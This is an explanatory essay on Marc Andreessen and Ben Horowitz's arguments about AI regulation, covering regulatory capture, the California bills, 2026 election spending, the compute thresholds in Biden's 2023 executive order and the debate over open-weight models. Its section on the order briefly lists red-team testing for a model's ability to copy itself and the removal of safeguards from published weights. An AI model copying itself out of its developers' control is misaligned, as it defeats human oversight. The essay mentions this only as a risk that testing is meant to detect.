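# Andreessen and Horowitz on AI Regulation, Open-Source Models and the Biden Executive Order

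## The hosts and their claim that safety rules protect large AI companies

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are American technology investors who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. The firm buys stakes in young companies and makes most of its money on the few that grow large. Andreessen began as a programmer. He co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser (Shin, 2023), and then co-founded the browser company Netscape, where Horowitz worked as a manager. The two later built a software company that Hewlett-Packard bought in 2007.

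Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz host *The Ben & Marc Show*. The episodes listed on a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast* page date back to 2 August 2023 and cover subjects from Hollywood to higher education. Several from 2024 are about technology policy.

Both men have a financial stake in government policy on AI. Their firm invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to figures from The Information cited by TIME. It has also held shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so its interests extend beyond what the hosts call "Little Tech", meaning startups as opposed to the largest technology companies. Andreessen joined Facebook's board in 2008 and was still a director of its parent company, Meta, in July 2023, when *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reported on his views. Meta builds its own AI models and lets others download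 them.

### The capture argument

The hosts' central claim is that rules presented as protection against dangerous AI would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some firms in it, shapes the rules or the regulators for its own benefit. George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few firms each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they organise and lobby for it, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use it to control who may enter the market.

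Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in a 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists" that moral campaigners can give cover to businesses that profit from a regulation. His example was the American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on principle, and bootleggers liked them because they removed the legal competition for a day.

Andreessen (2023) applied this to AI in a June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists of AI as people who sincerely fear a catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it") and the bootleggers as chief executives who would earn more behind a regulatory barrier. He and Horowitz returned to the theme on their show on 21 October 2023, nine days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Their firm reissued the episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben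 Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), in January 2026. StationLM's transcript of the same title (2026) does not label the speakers, but it is mostly clear from the exchanges who is talking.

The essay and the episode together describe a sequence in which sincere advocates raise an alarm and large companies then ask for regulation. Andreessen said in the episode that the companies never ask on their own behalf, because officials would laugh at them if they did, so they ask on behalf of "the little people". The rules that follow cost money to obey. On a different a16z podcast, *Bio Eats World*, Andreessen described a market in which an AI company needs "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", as Confino quoted him. A company with ten employees cannot pay for that many staff. Finally, Andreessen said in the episode, the revolving door tempts regulators to please big companies that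 they know may hire them later.

Andreessen also described a mechanism in that episode that requires no lobbying. He asked Horowitz to imagine chairing the US nuclear regulator in 1973. He said the chairman would take the blame for an accident but get no credit for a new reactor, so the safe course would be to refuse approval.

Andreessen says only the bootleggers gain, whereas in Yandle's account the Baptists also get what they wanted, a ban on Sunday liquor sales. If Yandle is right, a company's selfish support for a rule is no sign that the rule will fail at its stated purpose.

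The hosts support the darker version of this claim with the example of banking. Horowitz said on the show that after the 2008 financial crisis everyone meant to reduce the country's reliance on giant banks, but "we basically got the opposite". In his essay, Andreessen blames the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main reform law, and describes the surviving giants as "much, much larger now". *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), by a16z's head of government affairs, adds that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the act.

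The hosts' facts are roughly right, but their causal claim is shaky. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew from about $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 to about $3.9 trillion at the end of 2023, but the US economy nearly doubled in dollar terms over the same years. Small banks had been disappearing for decades before Dodd-Frank. The number of insured banks and savings institutions fell from about 18,000 in the mid-1980s to about 8,000 by the end of 2009. The collapse in new banks after the crisis fits the hosts' account better, but the economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) that at least three quarters of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation.

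The hosts instead want policy to be "pro-market", not merely "pro-business". Andreessen said on the show that a pro-business government can be content with three or four giants whose lobbyists write the regulations, while a pro-market government gives no company special privileges and lets in as many competitors as possible. Horowitz argued that this would work in AI because companies become less adaptive as they age. Google, for example, invented much of the technology but was slow to respond when OpenAI released its product. New firms and open-source models could challenge today's leaders in the same way if the law allows it.

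### Sam Altman's licence

This argument drew its force from a proposal by OpenAI. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a US Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, and for audits by outside experts. Altman said the scheme should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, published its own plan for licensing highly capable models. It would also have required those models to run in licensed data centres, and Microsoft was already one of the world's largest data-centre operators.

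On its face, such a licence would have burdened only the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models. Andreessen published his essay three weeks after the hearing, warning of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He did not name the executives he meant, and an a16z spokesperson declined to identify the "big companies" when Confino asked.

The cartel worry is stronger than it first looks, because the exemption for small firms protects them only while they stay small. A startup that wants to challenge OpenAI must eventually outgrow the exemption, and it then needs permission that OpenAI already has. The agency granting permission would also have to learn from someone what safe practice is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance tend to seek expertise, and that the dominant companies supplying it have their own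 interests at stake. Regulatory capture therefore "need not be a corrupt" process, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it. That paper also warns that lawyers, health care companies, universities and other groups whose income AI threatens would lobby a central regulator, a danger the hosts mention less.

Air travel is a stronger precedent here than banking. McCune cites the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 as a case where coherent federal oversight arrived too late. The same act created a board that decided which airlines could fly which routes, and the board admitted no new major carriers in the forty years before Congress deregulated the industry. But throughout that period federal officials also certified aircraft designs as safe, and a manufacturer whose design passed got its certificate even if a competitor such as Boeing objected.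 An AI licence could have resembled either system, depending on details Altman never supplied, above all whether the agency could refuse an applicant for any reason other than safety.

The incumbents also did not unite behind Altman's call for licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, argued against a new agency and for rules on particular uses of AI. Congress passed no licensing law. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licensing to keep out competitors, it probably would not have dropped the idea so easily, though it may have been telling each Congress what it wanted to hear.

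### Who backed the California bills

Testimony is cheap, and a bill with a text is a better test of what companies want. California has supplied two.

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and the state attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did a16z. Large AI companies that wanted safety rules to keep rivals out would probably have supported it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon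 Musk, who owned the lab xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that it covered only the largest models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

McCune, by contrast, says "some versions of the bill" would have burdened research labs, individual coders and hobbyists as heavily as the technology giants. The first draft gives this claim some support, because it had no cost threshold and covered any model that might match the performance of the very largest. Legislators added the $100 million threshold during 2024, and it was in the bill that reached Newsom.

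SB 53 followed in 2025 and required less of developers. It requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it imposes its heavier duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not and asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead. Newsom signed it that September. A16z complained that the law still regulated how companies develop models.

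Anthropic best fits the role of the bootlegger. It endorsed SB 53 and leaned towards supporting SB 1047 after legislators amended it. Only SB 53 became law, and Anthropic had to change little to comply because it already published much of what the law requires. But the law does little to keep out smaller competitors, since it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. Across the two bills, large AI companies more often resisted binding rules or tried to soften them.

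*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies pursue it. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. The hosts describe capture as too much regulation, which was not the experts' main concern. Fifteen of the experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials consider, 13 described direct advocacy, and ten pointed to industry's influence over academic research. The interviews record informed opinion and cannot show how often any of these tactics succeeds.

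### Motives, and rules that are too weak

The hosts' banking example leaves out the later loosening of Dodd-Frank, which had put stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress in 2015 to raise that threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. His bank, with about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the looser regime had impeded its supervisors. In this case, an industry shaped the rules for its own benefit by getting less regulation. Concern about regulatory capture should therefore extend to lobbying for weaker rules, including when a venture capital firm asks lawmakers not to regulate the companies it has invested in.

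Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, made this point more bluntly in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay. He wrote that Andreessen accuses researchers of being paid to attack AI but never asks about his own motives, although Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds.

Whether an AI system could help somebody build a biological weapon depends on the system, not on the finances of the bootleggers or anyone else who raises the question. Andreessen partly concedes this. He writes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". But a few paragraphs later he questions the motives of people who fear that AI will cause extinction, calling some of them "paid to be doomers".

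People's motives do matter when judging claims of theirs that can't be checked, or the details of a rule they helped draft. On the show, Andreessen also argued for discounting AI scientists' warnings because inventors are bad at predicting what their inventions will do. He said Thomas Edison expected people to use the phonograph to listen to sermons. This seems fair, but it applies equally to an inventor or investor who predicts that everything will turn out well.

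### "Regulate use, not development"

The hosts do not oppose all laws on AI. Andreessen argues in his essay that hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses, and he says he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that is legal. If one is found, he writes, "we ban that use." He also wants governments to use AI for defence, including against cyberattacks and disease. He wants both big companies and startups to be free to build AI as fast as they can, with no barriers to open source.

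A16z has since built a policy programme on this argument. In 2024 the hosts published *The Little Tech Agenda*, whose premise, as a16z summarises it, is that harmful government policies "now pose the greatest threat" to American startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, an episode of another a16z podcast, Perault and McCune (2025) argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development.

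In December 2025 the firm offered Congress a roadmap for federal legislation. It would bar children under 13 from using AI without a parent's permission, state that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and create a federal office to study the security-related capabilities of AI systems, according to The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*. States could still enforce their own civil and criminal laws against harmful uses of AI. The week before, President Trump had signed an order pressing states to drop their own AI regulations, so the proposal partly broke with the White House.

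The case for regulating use is that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a bomb. Its developer cannot foresee every use, and making developers answer for all of them would most burden those with the fewest lawyers. Regulating use also leaves courts and prosecutors to deal with harms that have happened.

That last advantage is also a weakness, because criminal law mostly works after the event, by punishing people who can be caught and who care about punishment. It works well against fraud but badly against someone who releases a pathogen and dies of it, or against a fault in the model that no user intended or could have detected. When products carry such risks, governments usually regulate their design as well as their use. Drivers need licences, and cars must also meet federal safety standards before anyone may sell them. The dispute is therefore about whether frontier models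 can cause harm on a scale that punishment afterwards cannot deter. Andreessen predicts in the essay that good people with AI will stop bad people with AI, but he gives little evidence that defence will keep up with attack.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The hosts have described how large companies shape rules through lobbying, and they now lobby a good deal themselves. McCune says the firm built its political programme so that entrepreneurs would not be shut out by "entrenched interests". The firm has also worked with at least one such interest, Microsoft. Andreessen and Horowitz's episode of 5 November 2024, *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, followed a joint policy statement by a16z and Microsoft's leaders, according to its notes, which add that it was "time to find common ground".

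Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen had warned in 2023 of AI executives who would use public fear to win protection from the state, but by 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, was another of the biggest donors to this campaign for light regulation. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated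 nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, which puts safety duties on developers of the largest models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future's spending may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

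After that, both networks grew cautious. Sledge calculated from federal filings that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

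Win rates are a poor guide to how such groups did because, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed, they pad their records with safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, although cryptocurrency supplied most of that money. Party also explains part of the result. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those Public First supported. The results on AI data centres were clearer. According to Stan, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day.

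## The October 2023 executive order and its computing thresholds

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order) five months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The order did not create one. Most of its text assigns tasks to federal departments, on subjects ranging from immigration to consumer fraud. The hosts' later attacks centred on section 4.2, which deals with the largest AI models.

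### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to demand information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term means a broadly capable model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from attack. It also had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run and modify it) and how it protected them.

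Finally, the company had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote guidance on these tests, companies had to share the results of any they had already run on a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

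Section 4.2 let the government find out what a company was doing, but it did not let Commerce forbid a training run or block a release. A company with alarming test results had to report them but could still publish the model. Altman's proposed licence would have let an agency stop the company.

The order left Commerce to define which models and clusters counted, and supplied thresholds for the meantime:

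- 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) for models in general
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second, at theoretical maximum, for a cluster in one data centre with fast internal networking

A cluster of that size would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard for training large models. At full capacity, it could do 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

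On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. It proposed permanent rules on 9 September, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly reports covering the past quarter and any plans for the next six months. Commerce promised to keep the reports confidential. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven reports with nothing new in them. The proposal kept the 10^26 figure but had no separate threshold for biological models.

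The legal basis was a little strained. For its rule, which it never finished, Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries the military depends on. The department argued that arms makers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how many existed and whether they were reliable. That was a reasonable interest, but an indirect justification for asking about self-copying software.

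### What the thresholds meant for a startup

A standard estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. It was among the most capable models in the world, and Meta could have doubled the training computation without reaching the general threshold.

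An H100 chip running at about 40 percent of its peak does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $139 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. This estimate is slightly low, because the same speed implies 26 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta reported about 31 million. It also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

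A company that can spend $139 million on one training run can also afford to pay someone to write a quarterly report. The startups that reach the general threshold are companies like Elon Musk's xAI, which raised $6 billion in May 2024 from investors including a16z. Nearly every other startup had no reports to file under that threshold.

On the same assumptions, reaching the biological threshold of 10^23 operations costs about $139,000, enough to rent a hundred chips for a month. A university laboratory can pay that. In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, reported that training its protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. For a small biology company, the staff time spent on reports might have cost a noticeable fraction of what the training did.

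There was a reason for the lower threshold, since a model trained only on genomes might help someone design a pathogen even if it can't generate text. But a complaint on behalf of Little Tech fits this part of the order best. The order applied the lower threshold until Commerce defined its own conditions, and Commerce's proposal would have dropped it.

### From "quite benign" to "an OPEC of AI"

Andreessen's early verdict on the order was mild. On 30 January 2024, in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him for the best and worst things about it. Andreessen said the order "didn't overtly attempt to kill AI" and was "quite benign" in its direct commands, and that officials had discussed much worse. He objected that it had encouraged about 15 agencies to bring AI under their authority "in undefined ways", which would mean a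 long period of confusion about who was in charge.

That worry was fair, because a startup selling an AI product for hiring or lending could hear from several agencies at once, and staying below a compute threshold would not exempt it. The worry is quite different from the charge that followed.

On 16 July 2024, in the *Trump Vs. Biden* episode of their own show, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates' technology policies and announced that they would support Trump. Hetzner, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, quotes Andreessen's warning that the Biden administration was going to create "basically an OPEC of AI", a reference to the group of oil-exporting states that limits production to keep prices up. Andreessen wondered whether officials did not understand what they were doing or wanted a cartel. The episode's video description, which FinTech Weekly reproduced,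 lists a chapter titled "Discussion on Executive Order limiting math operations in AI".

Section 4.2 of the order put a reporting duty on the largest developers and left everyone below the thresholds alone. The order did not limit the number of computing operations, just as requiring American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 does not limit those transactions. Section 4.2 also does not much resemble OPEC, whose members agree to hold back supply, and it gave no company a right that its competitors lacked.

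The order's text did not change between January and July, so a revision cannot explain the harsher charge. The order's review of open-weight models, which worried the firm a good deal, may have contributed, but the hosts say the main reason was what they heard from officials in private.

### What officials said about classifying mathematics

There are several versions of the story. In the one he told on the July 2024 show, Andreessen said the hosts had warned the administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its applications, might mean banning kinds of mathematics. He said officials replied, "verbatim", that whole areas of physics had been made secret in the nuclear era and that they would do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". He said he could not tolerate linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers on which AI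 models run, becoming a state secret.

Andreessen told the story again to the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In this version, he raised the objection himself, asking how anyone could lock down mathematics that is taught everywhere. The threat was now something the government would carry out if it decided it needed to. He added the claim that officials had told him not to fund AI startups because the government would allow only two or three big companies and would protect them from competition. He had said much the same to Joe Rogan shortly after the election, describing meetings that spring as "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in", in remarks quoted by Inside Analysis.

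Horowitz gave his version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (February 2026). He said that he himself had made the argument about mathematics, and that a single official answered "Yes, we can do that", pointing to nuclear physics in the 1940s. Horowitz thought the precedent was bad even on its own terms, because the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway.

In every version, an official said that the government had classified physics and could do so again with AI. The versions differ on who spoke and on whether the official meant that the government had the power to do this, might do it or planned to. Faulty memory could explain the differences, or two people may have made the point in the same meeting. The hosts do not name the official. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them as saying on the July show that they had met Jeff Zients, the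 White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary.

The claim about two or three permitted companies is harder to believe. In another passage that Techdirt quotes from the July show, Horowitz complained that White House officials thought they knew "only a few companies will be able to field big models". That was a forecast about cost, which many people in the industry shared. By the winter, Andreessen was describing a government decision about which companies to allow. The officials may have said both things, or Andreessen may have turned a forecast into a threat as he retold it.

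Altman, whose company would have been among the few chosen, rejected the story when Weiss asked him about it. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that nobody had proposed anything like it in his meetings with the administration and other companies, and that he doubted the administration was competent enough to do it. His denial is only weak evidence against the story, because he had a strong reason to deny a cartel that included him and was not in the hosts' meetings.

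Ben Buchanan, who was Biden's special adviser on AI and now advises Anthropic, has spoken about the policy in general terms. When the journalist Ezra Klein raised Andreessen's criticism in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, Buchanan replied that officials should understand what they are doing before they act, and that his team had built institutions for its successors to use. In a 2026 interview on Practical AI, he said that "competition is good between companies" and that safety did not require "incredibly cumbersome regulations". He did not address the remark about mathematics in either answer.

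In 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's account, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026). Sacks was not in the Biden administration, so his agreement adds no evidence for the account.

It seems likely that an official said something of the kind, because there is a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private. Congress has passed no such law for AI, and the government's attempts to control encryption code in the 1990s ran into free-speech rulings. The linear algebra that AI uses is already in undergraduate textbooks. A government could realistically classify only the details of how frontier labs train their models, and the labs already keep most of those secret. The only evidence that the administration meant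 to do any of this is still the hosts' account, and neither the order nor Commerce's proposed rule contains a step towards it.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Some of the criticism would be valid even if the meeting had never happened, because regulators care about what a model can do, and training compute measures the effort that went into training it.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made this case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She showed that small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones, and concluded that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed threshold. If governments used thresholds at all, she wanted them to be updated as the field changed and combined with other measures of risk. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on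 Proposed Rule* (2024), Omaar also objected to the use of computing thresholds.

Horowitz said on the July show that White House officials had apparently "never heard of distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains much of the ability at lower cost. He was pointing to a weakness in the computing threshold, because a distilled model can fall far below it and still be nearly as capable as the original.

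Better algorithms have the same effect. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 a little over two years later. One example is V3, a model the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters on any one token. The 6ND estimate for V3 is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 beat Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

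In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds only as a way to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Developers can calculate compute before training begins, outsiders can check it, and it tracks capability well enough for this purpose. Heim and Koessler argued that compute should trigger reporting and testing, and that the test results should then determine what precautions a model needs. The 2023 order used compute in roughly this way but required only reports.

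This defence answers much of the distillation objection. The first model to acquire a dangerous ability will usually be one of the largest of its time, and the government can learn from a report on it what smaller models will be able to do in a year or two. Reporting does not stop the smaller models, but section 4.2 offered only a warning, and a rough measure is adequate for that.

Attacking thresholds on behalf of startups is also awkward, because the obvious alternative, judging models by their abilities, requires someone to test each model to find out whether the law covers it. Under a compute threshold, a company with ten employees can establish that it is exempt with one multiplication.

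Staff at a16z have since argued that regulators are acting before they have enough evidence. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* (2026), Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said that sensible rules depend on knowing the "marginal risk" of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems, and that researchers do not yet know it. Horowitz had made a similar point on the July show, comparing early regulation of AI to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour. But the order outlawed nothing, and test results from the largest models are evidence that would help to measure marginal risk. The firm would have a better argument if it said that the government could get those results through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a federal institute test their models before release, although such agreements leave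 out any company that declines to sign.

### Could reporting have grown into licensing?

This is the most serious objection because it concerns what the order might have become. The Commerce Department could change the thresholds without asking Congress. Once officials received a report of a dangerous model, they would also be under pressure to act.

The Biden administration itself supplied the best evidence for the fear that the threshold would be put to a second, stricter use. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule on AI exports that included new controls on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not released them, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule picked out those models by training compute, as the 2023 order had, and the threshold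 was again 10^26. Within fifteen months, the same threshold had gone from triggering a report to triggering a licence requirement for sending weights to much of the world. The requirement did not cover training a model or releasing it domestically, and it rested on export law instead of the Defense Production Act. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

A fixed threshold also catches more companies over time as chips get cheaper. If the price of an operation halves every two and a half years, a run that costs $139 million today will cost about $35 million in five years. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. They found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. Dean Ball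 and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) regulating companies instead of models, for example based on how much a company spends on AI research.

Lawmakers have responded to some of these criticisms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its computing threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but applies its heavier duties only to companies above a revenue threshold. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, starts from the same computing threshold. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which directly addresses Horowitz's objection.

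The European Union set a lower threshold. Since August 2025, its AI Act has presumed that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. Llama 3.1 405B is well over that threshold. At the prices assumed above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can raise in its first year. Of the general thresholds now in law, this one comes closest to the burden the hosts described.

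### The revocation

Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the 2023 order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department's rule was still a proposal, so the quarterly reports never began. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in an order Trump signed in 2026.

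## The proposal to restrict open-source models

The 2023 order also raised the question of whether companies should be free to publish a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy. The hosts call such models open source, although most are more precisely "open-weight" because the developer withholds the training data and code.

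In section 4.6 of the executive order, Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on open-source models, but did not restrict them. The text in the Federal Register mentions "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards".

Andreessen and Horowitz objected within days, signing an open letter to Biden from a16z. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack also signed it. McNamara (2023), another signatory, wrote in *Open Source AI* that the signatories thought the order's definitions were too broad and that open models were safer because outsiders could find their flaws.

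The letter also falsely claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can follow how AI models reach their answers. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter, and he and Martin Casado of a16z both admitted that the claim was wrong. The firm had made the same claim to the UK Parliament.

Early in 2024, Horowitz went to Washington to meet lawmakers and White House officials. In an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), he said parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". He also said "Shame on us", blaming his own side for having stayed out of the conversation.

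### What the government's review concluded

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote the report after receiving 332 written comments. It published its conclusions on 30 July 2024, two weeks after the hosts endorsed Trump on their show. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of any model then available.

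NTIA argued in its *Recommendations* that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. A ban would also have made it harder to gather that evidence. NTIA wanted officials to choose warning signs for each danger in advance and to watch the best closed models, whose abilities tend to appear later in open ones. It called the delay between the two the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best during that time, because once an ability appears in an open model, it may be impossible to remove from circulation.

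If the closed labs had captured the process, as Horowitz charged, it would probably not have ended with advice against restricting their open competitors. His worry in February was still reasonable, since nobody knew how the review would end, and NTIA kept even pre-release licensing on its list of possible future measures.

### Competition

On the October 2023 episode, Horowitz said that letting new companies and open-source AI compete was "the best kind of way to break that monopoly", according to StationLM's transcript. When a model's weights are public, any cloud company can host it, so the price falls towards the cost of running it, and dissatisfied customers can switch hosts and keep using the same model.

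Events in 2026 support him. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American companies were increasingly choosing such models. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) described the shift as a threat to the market dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The hosts usually have American startups in mind as challengers, but Moonshot puts the same pressure on prices.

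Open models weaken a monopoly only as long as rich organisations keep releasing them. Very few organisations can afford to train a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz, and any of them can stop publishing models when it no longer pays. Most users will also rent a model of that size from a host instead of running it themselves, because at one byte each, its parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips.

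### Inspection

Andreessen made the security argument to Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler in January 2024. Companies used to hide their source code so that attackers could not find its flaws. He called this "security through obscurity" and said it failed because the flaws were still there, and anyone who stole the code could find them all. He argued that it is safer to publish the code, let many people look for flaws, and design it to stay secure even when everyone can read it.

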